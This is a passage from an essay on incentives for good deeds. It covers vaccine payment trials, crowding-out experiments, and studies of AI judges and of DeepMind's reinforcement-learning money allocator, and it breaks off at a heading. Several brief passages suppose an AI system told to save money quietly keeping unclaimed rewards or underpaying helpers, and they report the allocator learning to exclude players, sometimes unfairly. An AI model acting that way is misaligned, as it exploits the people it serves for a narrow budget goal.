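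In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated within 30 days. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points. The difference remained 50 days after the survey, so the payment probably did more than hurry people who were about to get vaccinated anyway. The payment worked about equally well across income, education and other groups.

Three other groups got no money but did a short exercise meant to persuade them. One group listed four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated, another wrote down convincing arguments for vaccination, and the third took a quiz about the vaccine's safety. Across the three groups, the exercises raised the share who said they intended to get vaccinated by 1.8 percentage points. The share who got vaccinated rose by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Listing people who would benefit, the exercise closest to an appeal to kindness, did no better than the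 other two.

The same team later ran a trial with 5,324 people and found a larger effect. *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reports that a guaranteed $20 raised vaccination rates by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. So most of the people who responded to the payment would not otherwise have been vaccinated, but some would have done it later anyway. The team's *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (2026) also reports a long-run increase.

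If payment damages people's motives, the harm might show up later or in some other part of life. Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested for such harm in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. They followed Swedes whom researchers had offered money for a first dose, and in a separate study they told Americans about payments their states were offering. They measured later vaccinations, other health behaviour, morals and civic responsibility, trust in vaccine providers, and whether people felt coerced. They found no harm, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small negative effects.

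This is the best evidence against the fear that paying for one good act makes people worse in general. It also bears on the worry about autonomy, because the researchers asked directly about self-determination. But it concerns modest payments for a vaccine, and people might feel differently about a payment they relied on every month.

A German trial that included all 41,548 adults in a mid-sized city had less favourable results (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025, *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*). Offering money had no direct effect on first doses, second doses or boosters. People who lived with someone who had received the offer were less likely to get a booster than people in the control group. In the Swedish trial of 2024, by contrast, relatives of people who received an offer became more likely to get vaccinated.

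It is not clear why the two countries differ. Campos-Mercade and colleagues warned in 2021 that results might depend on how many people were already vaccinated, when the offer came and who made it. A payment to one person can change what the rest of the household does, in either direction, and an allocator that tracks only the people it pays would miss these effects.

*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a 2023 review, found little sign that payments backfire but gave reasons for caution about how much they achieve. Some studies found no effect, the benefits seemed likely to be short-lived, and people hesitant about vaccines mostly did not respond to money.

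### What happens to unpaid help

Most schemes pay only up to a limit. A blood service might reward one donation a year, or a town might pay for two lifts a month. Someone who already did more than that earns nothing for the rest, so the reward gives them no financial reason to do more or less. If they do less anyway, the reward has weakened their wish to help.

Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, built an experiment around this idea. In early 2024 they gave money to 2,058 people in villages in northern Senegal, who could keep it or give some of it to a local mosque, clinic or school. Each person made the choice twice:

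- Without a reward, they received 1,200 CFA francs (about $2, or half a day's farm wage) and gave away as much as they liked.
- With a reward, they received 1,000 francs, plus a bonus of 200 if they gave at least 200.

Anyone who gave 200 francs or more therefore had 1,200 in total both times, and giving 500 earned no more than giving 200. A person who gave 500 without the reward had no financial reason to give a different amount with it.

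But people did give less. Among the 1,792 who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs without the reward, the average gift fell 13%, from 441 to 386 francs, a total drop of roughly 100,000 francs. The 116 people who had given less than 200 francs gave 181 francs more on average, or about 21,000 francs in total, which offset a fifth of that drop.

The most generous people cut their gifts the most. For every extra 100 francs that someone gave without the reward, their gift fell by a further 47 francs when the reward was on offer. Wealthier and better-educated people also reacted more strongly. Gifts fell by 88 francs when people made the unpaid choice first, but did not fall when they started with the reward. Lancker and colleagues conclude that payment does most harm where people already give freely, and that the harm largely disappears when the payment ends.

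The smaller sum available could also explain these results. With the reward, people had 1,000 francs to divide instead of 1,200. On average they gave 41% of the most they could give, compared with 40% without the reward. If villagers gave two-fifths of the available money in both cases, the amount they gave would fall in the same way without their having become any less kind.

Lancker and colleagues reply that a habit like this would lower gifts whichever choice came first. But people may also tend to give less the second time they are asked, with or without a reward. If the reward lowered gifts by about 36 francs and being asked a second time lowered them by about 53, people who made the unpaid choice first would give nearly 90 francs less with the reward, and people who made it second would give slightly more with the reward, which is what happened. The researchers acknowledge that with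 two choices per person they can't fully separate the effects. Interviewers were also supposed to toss a coin to decide the order, but 69% of people made the unpaid choice first, and the researchers suspect that some interviewers skipped the toss.

The finding about generous people has a similar weakness. Anyone who gives an unusually large amount once is likely to give less the next time. This chance variation would create a link between large gifts and large cuts in both orders, and the link was about equally strong in both. The experiment is still a reason for caution about payments, but the true effect could be well below 13%.

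A reward can also draw people away from other good acts. In the summer of 2014, people taking part in the Ice Bucket Challenge poured iced water over themselves on video and asked friends to do the same or donate. The challenge raised $100 million for the ALS Association, a charity that funds research into motor neurone disease, about 3,500% more than in the same months a year earlier. Critics asked which other charities had lost out. IZA World of Labor cites a survey by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to charity, in which donors said that about half of what they gave to one cause would otherwise have gone to others.

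This is only what donors said, but the possibility matters because the shift can do net harm. If a town pays residents to give lifts to hospital and one of them stops cooking for her sick sister to make time, the sister may lose more than the passengers gain. People may also feel that a good deed entitles them to skip the next one, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. According to IZA World of Labor, researchers know too little about either effect because they need data on many kinds of help at once and usually have data on only one. The town's AI would have the same problem, since residents have little reason to report help that the app doesn't pay for.

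### Giving the money back

In the Gothenburg experiment, women who could donate their fee to charity agreed as readily as women who were offered no fee. Some people also give up a reward after they have earned it, which Kirgios, Chang and colleagues (2020) call *motivation laundering* in *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*. Giving up the money lets them tell themselves that they did the good deed for the right reasons all along.

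An online experiment tested the idea on 763 people, who each earned $2 for writing a hopeful letter to a child in hospital over the holidays. Afterwards, everyone could give up some or all of the money. Before deciding, one group read a message suggesting they treat the joy and hope they had spread as their reward. A second group read a less flattering message, which suggested their reward was the practice in letter-writing. A third group got no message.

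| Message before the choice | Gave up some or all of the money | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| The joy and hope you've spread | 40.6% | 47 cents |
| The letter-writing practice | 29.0% | 36 cents |
| None | 27.1% | 31 cents |

The message about joy had more effect on people who had spent longer on their letters, perhaps because they had more to be proud of. Most people who read it still kept all their money. The message did not seem to leave people feeling bad, since about nine in ten in every group were willing to do a similar task again.

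The second experiment involved 17,968 members of an American gym chain who had earned about $2 each for exercising. An email invited them to keep the money or donate it back to the non-profit programme that had paid them. One version also suggested that their new healthy habits were their reward. The researchers counted everyone who did not reply as a donor. By that measure, about 91% of the people sent this version donated, compared with 90% of the others. The message added about one percentage point, and less when the email came later. Exercise mainly benefits the person who does it, so this experiment provides little evidence about kindness.

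A town could use the idea by asking residents, just after a good deed, whether they want to pass their reward on. This would help those who dislike being paid, and save some money. But Kirgios and colleagues did not test what happens when people know in advance that they will be asked, or are asked every month. An AI system told to save money could also abuse the question by keeping the reward of everyone who forgets to reply, which would save far more than persuading people to give theirs up.

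### Paying only the reluctant

The 2021 Swedish trial has the figures needed to work out what an extra vaccination costs. Suppose a town offers $24 to 100 people like those in the trial. Without the offer, 71.6 of them would get vaccinated within a month. With it, 75.8 do, and all of them collect the money:

75.8 × $24 = $1,819

Only 4.2 of these vaccinations are extra, so each extra one costs:

$1,819 ÷ 4.2 = $433

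About 94% of the money goes to people who would have got vaccinated for nothing. Based on the trial's p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 percentage points, which puts the cost of each extra vaccination between about $1,350 and $270. In the 2024 trial, offering $20 raised vaccination by 13 points in the short run, so each extra vaccination cost at most $154, even if everyone offered the money had collected it.

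Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that the payments are not a loss to society, because the money only moves from the government to citizens. But a council with a fixed budget still has to pay them. If its AI system is set to maximise extra vaccinations per dollar, the best strategy is to predict who would refuse without payment and make the offer only to them. The table shows what this would save per 100 people. The middle row assumes the system correctly identifies nine in ten reluctant people and nine in ten willing people.

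| Who gets the offer | People paid | Extra vaccinations | Total cost | Cost per extra vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75.8 | 4.2 | $1,819 | $433 |
| Those the AI predicts will refuse, with some mistakes | 10.9 | 3.8 | $263 | $69 |
| Only those who really would refuse | 4.2 | 4.2 | $101 | $24 |

The calculations assume that the payment deters nobody who would have come anyway, and that the AI is at least as good at identifying reluctant people whom money can persuade as it is at identifying other reluctant people.

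There are good reasons to pay reluctant people besides saving money. In Switzerland, lottery tickets worked best on less motivated blood donors, and if Lancker and colleagues are right, not paying generous people would protect their goodwill. In the Swedish vaccine trial, people with low incomes and no degree were less likely to get vaccinated, so an AI that targeted reluctant people would also direct more money to poorer people.

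The savings would be smaller than the table suggests. The money persuaded only about one in seven of the 28.4% of people who would otherwise have gone without the vaccine. The AI needs to find undecided people, who are harder to recognise than those who are firmly opposed. The payment worked about equally well in every group the researchers compared, so the AI could not tell much from a person's age or income about whether money would persuade them.

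The Swedish researchers, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, have tried another kind of targeting, which matches people to different types of reward according to their preferences. They proposed it in *Incentives, economic preferences and vaccination uptake* (2022), a plan for a trial of booster doses. In 2024 they reported that individually targeted rewards increased vaccinations, but by less than guaranteeing people $20. None of these trials tested an AI that pays only those it expects to refuse, so what follows is an argument about incentives.

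The most direct objection to such a system is that it pays kind people least. A woman who has driven her neighbours to hospital for years gets nothing, because the system correctly predicts that she will keep doing it for free, while a man who has always refused gets £20 a lift for the same work.

She can also change the prediction. Suppose she gives four lifts a month. If she stops for one month and the system predicts that she has become reluctant, it will offer her £20 a lift from then on, which is £80 a month, or £880 over the remaining 11 months of the year. During the month she stops, some of her neighbours have no way to get to hospital.

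The AI's records would then appear to confirm its mistake. She would have given no lifts without payment and four a month with it, just like someone who truly needed the money to be persuaded. As more people did the same, the system would record more reluctant residents and more apparent evidence that paying them works. Better predictions would not solve this, because they would have to be based on people's behaviour, and people would be changing their behaviour to influence the predictions. Those who were unwilling to let a neighbour down would go on helping without pay.

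Concern for reputation might limit this. If everyone knew that only reluctant people got paid, accepting £20 would publicly show that a resident was reluctant, so some would refuse it. The scheme would then pay only residents who didn't mind what others thought.

A simpler way to limit the cost is to pay everyone the same, but only while help is short. The Red Cross made its June 2026 gift card offer during a shortage, to anyone who came to give blood. People could still wait for a reward, as some donors in Ohio did, but nobody would be paid less for having been generous in the past. A town could similarly pay everyone who gives hospital lifts a higher rate during a bad winter. This would cost more per extra lift than perfect targeting, but it would not reward residents for refusing to help.

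### Single payments for acts that are easy to check

The trials are much better evidence than the early experiments about whether a modest reward gets more people to do a particular thing, but they provide less evidence about schemes that pay people month after month. According to IZA World of Labor, most studies looked at a reward offered once. Exceptions include the Italian day off and a programme in rural India that monitored teachers in informal schools and paid them for attendance. Teacher absences fell while the programme ran and stayed lower afterwards. Both results are encouraging, but the terms were fixed, so donors and teachers had no reason to change their behaviour to influence the next rate.

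Blood donation and vaccination are also unusually easy to verify. A nurse is present for both, and Sweden records vaccinations in a national register. The town's AI has only the driver's typed account and a photo of a parking ticket, which could be from a shopping trip. Even an honest report doesn't show how much good the driver did. A vaccine works equally well whether people came gladly or only for the money, but a visit to a lonely neighbour can go well or badly, so a town that wants to pay for good visits needs a way to judge them.

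## Volunteers judged by an AI: the food-bank experiment

A language model can judge good deeds cheaply. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) needed grades for about 4,000 photo captions. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

The saving would be worth less if people tried less hard for an AI judge than for a human one. Abel and colleagues tested whether they do, using people who had offered to help a food bank.

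### How the experiment worked

In July and August 2025, the researchers recruited 2,280 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each got $2 for about ten minutes. The researchers asked whether they would also spend a few minutes helping an unnamed good cause. The 1,491 who agreed then learned that the cause was a local food bank, watched a 72-second video about food shortages, and wrote a message asking people to donate.

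The researchers divided these volunteers at random into five groups of about 300. Two groups learned that "a group of people" would judge their messages, and three learned that an AI algorithm would. Volunteers in one group with human judges and one with an AI judge earned a cent a point, up to a dollar, plus $10 for a message among the 20 best. The other three groups earned nothing extra. One of them also learned that the AI had instructions to judge in a human-like way.

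The researchers timed the writing without telling anyone. They also offered an optional task, writing hashtags for the campaign, and let people donate up to 50 cents to the food bank. These are the average writing times, with the two unpaid AI groups combined:

| | No performance pay | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 294 seconds | 336 seconds |
| AI judge | 287 seconds | 313 seconds |

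With human judges, pay raised writing time by 42 seconds, or 14%. It did not reduce donations or the time people spent on hashtags, so there was no sign of the crowding out that earlier experiments had found.

Paid volunteers with an AI judge wrote for 23 seconds less than those with human judges. That is about half of what pay had added, although a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in 12. Among unpaid volunteers, the gap was only seven seconds and could easily be chance. Pay still added 26 seconds under the AI judge.

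### The less committed volunteers

The pattern is clearer when volunteers are split by their views on food shortages. Before the experiment, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much priority the US government should give to the problem, and the median was 80. Volunteers below the median wrote for 36 seconds less with an AI judge if they were unpaid, and about 40 seconds less if they were paid. The AI judge had no clear effect on volunteers above the median. The unpaid ones in that group wrote for about 21 seconds longer with it, but that could be chance.

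So pay did not solve the problem among less committed people. Those with both pay and an AI judge wrote for about as long as those with neither. Rewards for blood donors worked best on people who were not very keen to donate, so an AI judge could put off the same people a town's payments were meant to attract.

The split is only a rough measure of commitment. Someone who answered 70 still thought hunger deserved high priority, and the answers might partly reflect political views. But the pattern remained when the researchers took politics into account, and volunteers above the median donated 27% more to the food bank.

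A more serious difficulty is that the team had planned to treat writing time as exploratory, not as a main result. Their *Pre-analysis Plan*, which sets out the tests they intended to run, names donations and the quality of the messages, as rated by human readers, as the main measures of effort. Researchers register such plans so that they can't choose whichever outcome happens to show an effect.

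The results on the two main measures, message quality and donations, were weak. Among unpaid volunteers, an AI judge lowered quality by about two points out of 100, which was at best borderline statistically significant. It made almost no difference to quality among paid volunteers. Donations were 5 to 6% lower with an AI judge, but this could be chance. The strongest result on quality was a fall of 3.5 points among less committed unpaid volunteers.

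The time spent writing a message is also a poor guide to how useful it was. Volunteers who wrote for 162 seconds longer scored only about two points higher. At that rate, writing for 23 seconds less would lower the score by about 0.3 points, too little for a food bank to notice. The experiment gives better evidence that an AI judge reduces some people's willingness to make an effort than that it reduces the value of their help.

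### Doubt about the judge

Volunteers also rated the judging process from 0 to 10. Unpaid volunteers with human judges gave it 7.9 for identifying the most effective messages, 7.5 for fairness and 6.6 for transparency. With an AI judge, these ratings were lower by about 1.1, 0.7 and 0.5 points, so the largest drop was in confidence in the judge's ability to identify the most effective messages.

Abel and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Among the less committed volunteers, the AI judge reduced unpaid writing time by 41 seconds in this analysis. The gap shrank to 31 seconds when they adjusted for volunteers' opinions of the judge's ability, to 38 when they adjusted for opinions of its fairness, and to 39 for transparency. Doubts about ability could therefore account for about a quarter of the lost time, and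 concerns about fairness for much less.

The AI judge lowered the ability rating by about one point, and each additional point was associated with about ten more seconds of writing. Multiplying these figures roughly reproduces the ten-second reduction.

This fits the simple explanation that people see little reason to polish a message if they think the judge can't tell good work from bad. But the researchers did not randomly assign opinions of the judge, so someone who was bored by the task might have both written quickly and given the judge a low rating. Three-quarters of the lost time also remains unexplained.

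Doubt about the AI probably matters, but two other results suggest it can't be the full explanation. Committed volunteers doubted the AI about as much as the others did, yet they did not write for less time. People who thought well of technology had a better opinion of the AI judge than sceptics did, but among unpaid volunteers, the AI judge cut the optimists' writing time by about 32 seconds and did not cut the sceptics'.

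Doubt about an AI's judgement isn't always justified. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* describes an experiment in which a language model and human raters judged workers from the same imperfect but objective signs of performance. The model was substantially more accurate and, unlike the human raters, was not lenient. A fundraising message or a kind visit offers fewer objective signs, so it is harder to show people that they can trust the AI's score.

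### Why human-like criteria did not help

If people dislike AI judges because they expect them to consider only facts and figures, describing the AI differently might help. The researchers told one unpaid group that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. This was true, because they had added those criteria to GPT-4's prompt.

The volunteers took in the description and were about 20 percentage points more likely than those with the ordinary AI judge to think that emotional language and anecdotes would earn a good assessment. But they rated the AI as hardly any fairer or better at spotting good messages. They also wrote for 16 seconds less than those with the ordinary judge, a difference that could be due to chance.

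Abel and colleagues suggest that people can believe an AI has been told to look for sympathy and still doubt its ability to recognise it. If so, a town would gain little by adding words about sympathy to its scoring instructions. It might do better to publish how often the AI's scores agree with those given by the people who were helped, but the experiment did not test that.

People's beliefs about an AI's criteria can still change what they show it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applications for jobs and colleges. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. The difference disappeared when they first had to write down why their expectations about the AI might be wrong. In one study, people facing an AI also put less emphasis on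 ethical and social considerations, though this result was exploratory. A resident reporting a visit to a lonely neighbour might similarly list the time and the shopping but leave out the conversation.

People may think better of the software in some situations if it has a human manner. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) found that employees reacted less badly to a broken promise when the algorithmic manager had human-like traits. It also warned that such traits can make it less clear who is accountable.

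### Criticism from an AI, a week later

About a week after the writing task, 1,331 of the volunteers came back. They learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and whether it was among the 20 best. The researchers then invited them to write a campaign slogan for no pay.

Overall, the type of judge made no clear difference to the time volunteers spent on the slogan. Among people who had earned nothing for their message and now learned that it was below the median, those with an AI judge spent 12.6 seconds (about a fifth) less on the slogan than those with human judges. Abel and colleagues call this statistically significant, but by the figures in their table, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Even among people who scored above the median, those judged by the AI thought their judge less fair and less effective than those judged by humans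 did.

The AI judge might also put off donors. The researchers asked the people who had rated the messages a hypothetical question about giving to a charity that used AI to pick its messages. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, 30% said they would be less likely to give, and 3% said they would be more likely. The most common reason for being less likely to give was that using AI seemed inauthentic.

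### Other experiments with AI judges and managers

The closest evidence on helping comes from *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues. In one of their experiments, described in TUM's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), about 1,000 online workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person guided and evaluated the rest. The slogans were equally good, but when the researchers asked for tips to pass on to other workers, the workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice.

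In another of their studies, people read descriptions of workplaces. Algorithms reduced their wish to help when they evaluated performance, but not when they planned schedules. The effect remained when a human manager used the algorithm, so having an official sign off the AI's scores might not remove it.

People may also work less for a machine because they expect its standard to be lower. In an experiment in *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025), workers chose how many of 120 points to give a manager, and got a bonus if they gave enough. They gave about 11 fewer points when the manager had to set the threshold in advance and a rule applied it automatically. They thought the automatic process was just as fair, but wrongly expected a lower threshold.

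Almog and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their caption experiment by paying a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% among people with the same type of judge. The 208 workers still behaved differently depending on their judge. Those judged by ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time and pasted text into 20% of them, compared with 10% for those judged by a human. For a given length, their captions were worse, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. They also said that a high score pleased them less.

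Pasting explained the whole difference in time. If the food-bank volunteers also pasted more text when they had an AI judge, some of the missing 23 seconds may be due to help from a chatbot.

Other results are more favourable to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness, even though people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) found that workers did more when a human employer imposed a minimum target, but not when an algorithm did. However, workers controlled by a person were afterwards less likely to trust that person with any money.

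In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 players of the video game Minecraft make a pickaxe in three timed rounds. Human managers rated their work and paid them 29 cents a round on average. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, but the players did not feel less fairly treated or less motivated. A harsher AI paid 11 cents, and motivation fell. The researchers think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine. An AI told to save money could therefore underpay helpers for some time before anyone objected.

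### From one message to a whole town

The food-bank payments were tiny. Writing for 23 seconds longer would earn a volunteer about a third of a cent by the estimate above, not counting the small chance of winning the $10 prize. A driver who depends on £20 payments for giving hospital lifts would have much more reason to care whether the judge is accurate, and might either work harder to satisfy it or resent it more. The volunteers also spent about five minutes writing to strangers, whereas a driver sees her neighbour's relief when she arrives and may care less about who scores her report.

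Because everyone in the experiment had agreed to help before learning who the judge would be, the results can't show whether an AI judge would discourage people from volunteering in the first place. Residents of the town would know about the AI before they offered anyone a lift, so the least willing might never offer one.

The experiment used GPT-4, an old model by 2026, but the model's age matters less because volunteers wrote their messages before seeing any of its scores. They knew only that an AI would judge them, so they were reacting to the reputation of AI. A better model would help only if people believed it was better, and even that might not be enough. Volunteers who often used AI thought more highly of the AI judge, but there was no clear sign that they worked harder for it.

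If the AI had also set the rate of pay, volunteers would have had to decide whether to trust its choices about money as well as its judgement of their work.

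## An AI that allocates money to players: the DeepMind experiments

Google DeepMind has tested how people respond when an AI decides how much money each of them gets. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI to allocate money in an online game and then tested it on people who played for real payments. In total, 4,952 people from Britain and the United States took part. Unlike the food-bank AI, which only scored messages, DeepMind's AI set the payments itself and changed them every round based on what the players had done.

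### The game

Four strangers share a pool of 200 coins. Each round, the allocator divides the pool between them, and each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to return. Players earn the coins they keep, while the returned coins grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. If the pool is empty, nobody gets anything more. Games in the first three experiments lasted 40 rounds, but the players did not know this. The researchers paid them for what they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, so that nobody could plan for the end of the game.

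If everyone returns about 71% of what they receive, the pool stays full. Each player gets 50 coins, keeps about 14 and returns about 36, and the 143 returned coins grow back to 200. Over 40 rounds, the group would earn nearly 2,300 coins. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 coins and the game ends. But in any single round, each player earns more by keeping more.

The researchers wrote several simple rules to compare with the AI. All of them mix equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player returned in the last round:

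player's share = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

The number *w* sets the mix. When it is 1, everyone gets the same. When it is 0, shares are fully proportional.

The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), shows a round in which each player received 50 coins. One player returned 14, another 28, and two returned nothing. The 42 returned coins grew to 58.8. The table shows how three versions of the rule would divide those 58.8 coins in the next round.

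| Player | Returned | Kept | Next share, equal (*w* = 1) | Next share, mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Next share, proportional (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 36 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| D | 28 | 22 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

With equal shares, a returned coin grows to 1.4 coins, but the player who returned it gets only a quarter of that, or 0.35, so a selfish player would return nothing. With proportional shares, the player gets back the full 1.4 as long as the pool is below its limit, so each player in effect has a private savings account that grows by 40% a round.

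The problem with these accounts is that players can empty them. If a player keeps 40% of every offer, the offers shrink by at least 16% a round, from 50 coins to less than one after 23 rounds. A player who returns nothing, even once, never receives anything again. Players can return only whole coins, so anyone offered less than one coin can't return anything and can't rebuild their account.

### From human games to a trained allocator

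An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more games than researchers could afford to run with people. Koster and colleagues therefore trained it in stages:

1. They recorded 303 games that people played under hand-written rules and 234 under a prototype AI.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people. Each network took in the current offers, the last round's returns and the size of the pool, and predicted how much a person would return. It also had a memory of the game so far.
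3. They trained the allocator by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a system step by step to increase a numerical reward. The allocator played game after game with the imitation players, and its reward was the total number of coins that all four kept. The reward did not include equality or fairness.
4. They stopped the training and tried the finished allocator on new people.

The allocator people played with could respond to their choices, but it was no longer learning from them. The experiments therefore did not test the risk that players would change their behaviour to influence its next version.

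Games with the imitation players closely matched games with new people in total earnings, inequality and how long the pool lasted, even under a rule the imitated people had never played with.

This part would be the hardest for the invented town to copy. DeepMind could train on the complete histories of 537 groups, but a town has only one history. If the town adjusted its rates monthly, 40 rounds would take more than three years.

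### The AI against fixed rules

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played the game, 40 under each of four allocators. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. It would be about 0.38 if one player earned five times as much as each of the other three.

| Allocator | Games that reached round 40 | Games that reached it with all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
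|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares usually led to rapid collapse, and inequality was low only because everyone earned little. Proportional shares kept more games going, but never with all four players. In a typical game, several players dropped out early and could not get back in.

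Players earned about 150% more in total under the AI than under the proportional rule, with much less inequality. Among the AI's games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings were also more equal, whereas under the proportional rule, games with higher earnings were less equal. The AI was not rewarded for equality, but probably produced it because four people returning coins can sustain the pool better than one.

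The AI's record on keeping everyone in the game is less clear. According to the paper, all four players were still active in 55% of the AI's surviving games, which gives the 36% in the table. But 55% of 26 surviving games is not a whole number, so the 55% may refer to all 40 games. If 36% is right, the AI did only slightly better than the mixed rule. Averaged over the whole game, it did not keep significantly more players active than the mixed rule. About a third of the AI's games collapsed before the end.

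### Short exclusions and generous readmission

When a player returned nothing, the AI often stopped paying them, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the proportional rule, returning nothing even once excluded a player permanently, while under equal shares it had no consequence until the pool ran out. Koster and colleagues compare the AI's policy to "generous tit-for-tat", a successful strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that punishes betrayal but soon goes back to cooperating. They think the generous offers get players to start returning coins again.

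The AI also divided the money more equally when the pool was full. To check that it was responding to the pool itself, the researchers gave it false readings of the pool's size in games with imitation players. It divided the money much as the proportional rule would when the reading was 90% too low, and more equally when the reading was too high.

The AI could only divide up coins and had not been programmed to punish, but it learned that offering someone nothing for a while increased the group's earnings. A town that allowed its AI to give only rewards could also end up punishing people, because losing a payment one relies on is in effect a penalty. To prevent this, the council would have to set a minimum payment as well as forbid fines.

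Some exclusions also look unfair. According to the 2024 version, the AI sometimes excluded players who had returned a sizeable amount in the previous round, which the simple rule described below did not do. The AI's reward counted only the group's total, so it included no penalty for unfairness. A player who missed five rounds of the game lost pennies, but if the town's AI did the same with monthly payments, a carer could lose five months of income after doing what the scheme required.

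### A rule that fits on one line

Because the AI was a neural network, its policy was hard to explain to players. The researchers tried to capture its main features in a rule that they could explain. They kept the formula above but let *w* depend on the size of the pool:

*w* = (pool ÷ 200)²²

They chose the exponent by trying about a hundred values on the imitation players. The high exponent makes the rule almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

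| Coins in the pool | Part of the pool divided equally | Offer to a player who last returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 coins |
| 195 | 57% | 28 coins |
| 190 | 32% | 15 coins |
| 180 | 10% | 4 coins |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

The rule lets players who return coins rebuild the pool, then brings everyone else back with enough money to take part. When the researchers tried versions that shared equally at an earlier stage, the readmitted players got too little to contribute much.

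The second experiment compared the AI, the simple rule and the proportional rule, with 40 groups each. Players earned more under the AI and the simple rule than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the first two. The simple rule also produced less inequality than the AI.

The researchers then trained a new AI on a larger set of 990 games and compared it with the simple rule in 160 groups. Players earned slightly more under this AI, but the simple rule again produced a more equal result. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

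These ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers explained the two allocators differently. They told players under the simple rule that the "manager" would tend to give to everyone when the field of "flowers" (the coins) was full, and to those who had returned the most when it was low. They told players under the AI only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, and deliberately made this message less informative. Each player also rated only one allocator, so nobody compared the two directly.

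The simple rule may therefore have been more popular because people knew what it was, because it paid more equally, or because it did not exclude people who had just contributed. An experiment that gave both groups the same vague message could separate the effect of the explanation from the other two. The comparison is still fair for a council, since it could print the simple rule in a leaflet but would struggle to do the same for a neural network.

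Another advantage of the simple rule is that a town's residents could dispute it. They could object that an exponent of 22 is too harsh and ask for 10, or check whether the council had applied the rule correctly to them. To dispute the AI's decisions, they would have to argue about its training. Koster and colleagues conclude that AI could help by informing human policymakers instead of replacing them, and the AI's most useful product here may have been the simple rule, which people can apply without it.

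In simulations, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the new AI's reward. The larger the penalty, the more equal the players' earnings became and the less the group earned in total. A council would have to decide how much of the group's total earnings it was willing to give up for equality before it could say which of the two allocators was better.

### Three games in a row

People might cooperate under an unfamiliar allocator only until they learn how to exploit it. To test this, the researchers had 80 new groups play three games in a row. Half the groups played with the newer AI and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

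The AI's groups earned more than groups under the proportional rule in all three games. The gap grew as players gained experience, with earnings rising between the first game and the third under the AI and falling under the proportional rule.

Part of the contrast could come from the instructions. The researchers told players under the proportional rule that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but also that a player who took more might earn more than the others. That may have tempted some of them to take more. The experiment also left out the simple rule, so we don't know whether that rule's results would have held up as well over several games.

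### What the game leaves out

Players returned coins by moving a slider, so they could not fake a contribution the way a resident can fake a report. Every returned coin grew by 40%, so the allocator had exact figures for how much each player returned and how much good it did, while a town's AI would have to estimate both.

The experiments also give almost no evidence about crowding out. Returning coins can be an act of kindness, but under a good allocator it is also an investment, so even a selfish player might do it. Unlike the Senegalese and Swedish experiments, DeepMind's game had no unpaid version for comparison, and the researchers did not test whether players shared less, or more, after the allocator was removed. They could have tested this by adding a few rounds of equal shares at the end and comparing the players with people who had never played with the AI. That would also have shown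 whether the players had come to depend on it.

The researchers set the AI's goal as the group's total earnings, and players who would have preferred a smaller but more equal total had no way to say so. Players also could not talk to each other, agree on a rule of their own or appeal against an exclusion, though residents of a real town could do at least some of these things. Koster and colleagues left these options out deliberately, because they wanted to know whether an allocator could sustain cooperation without them.

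### An allocator trained on votes

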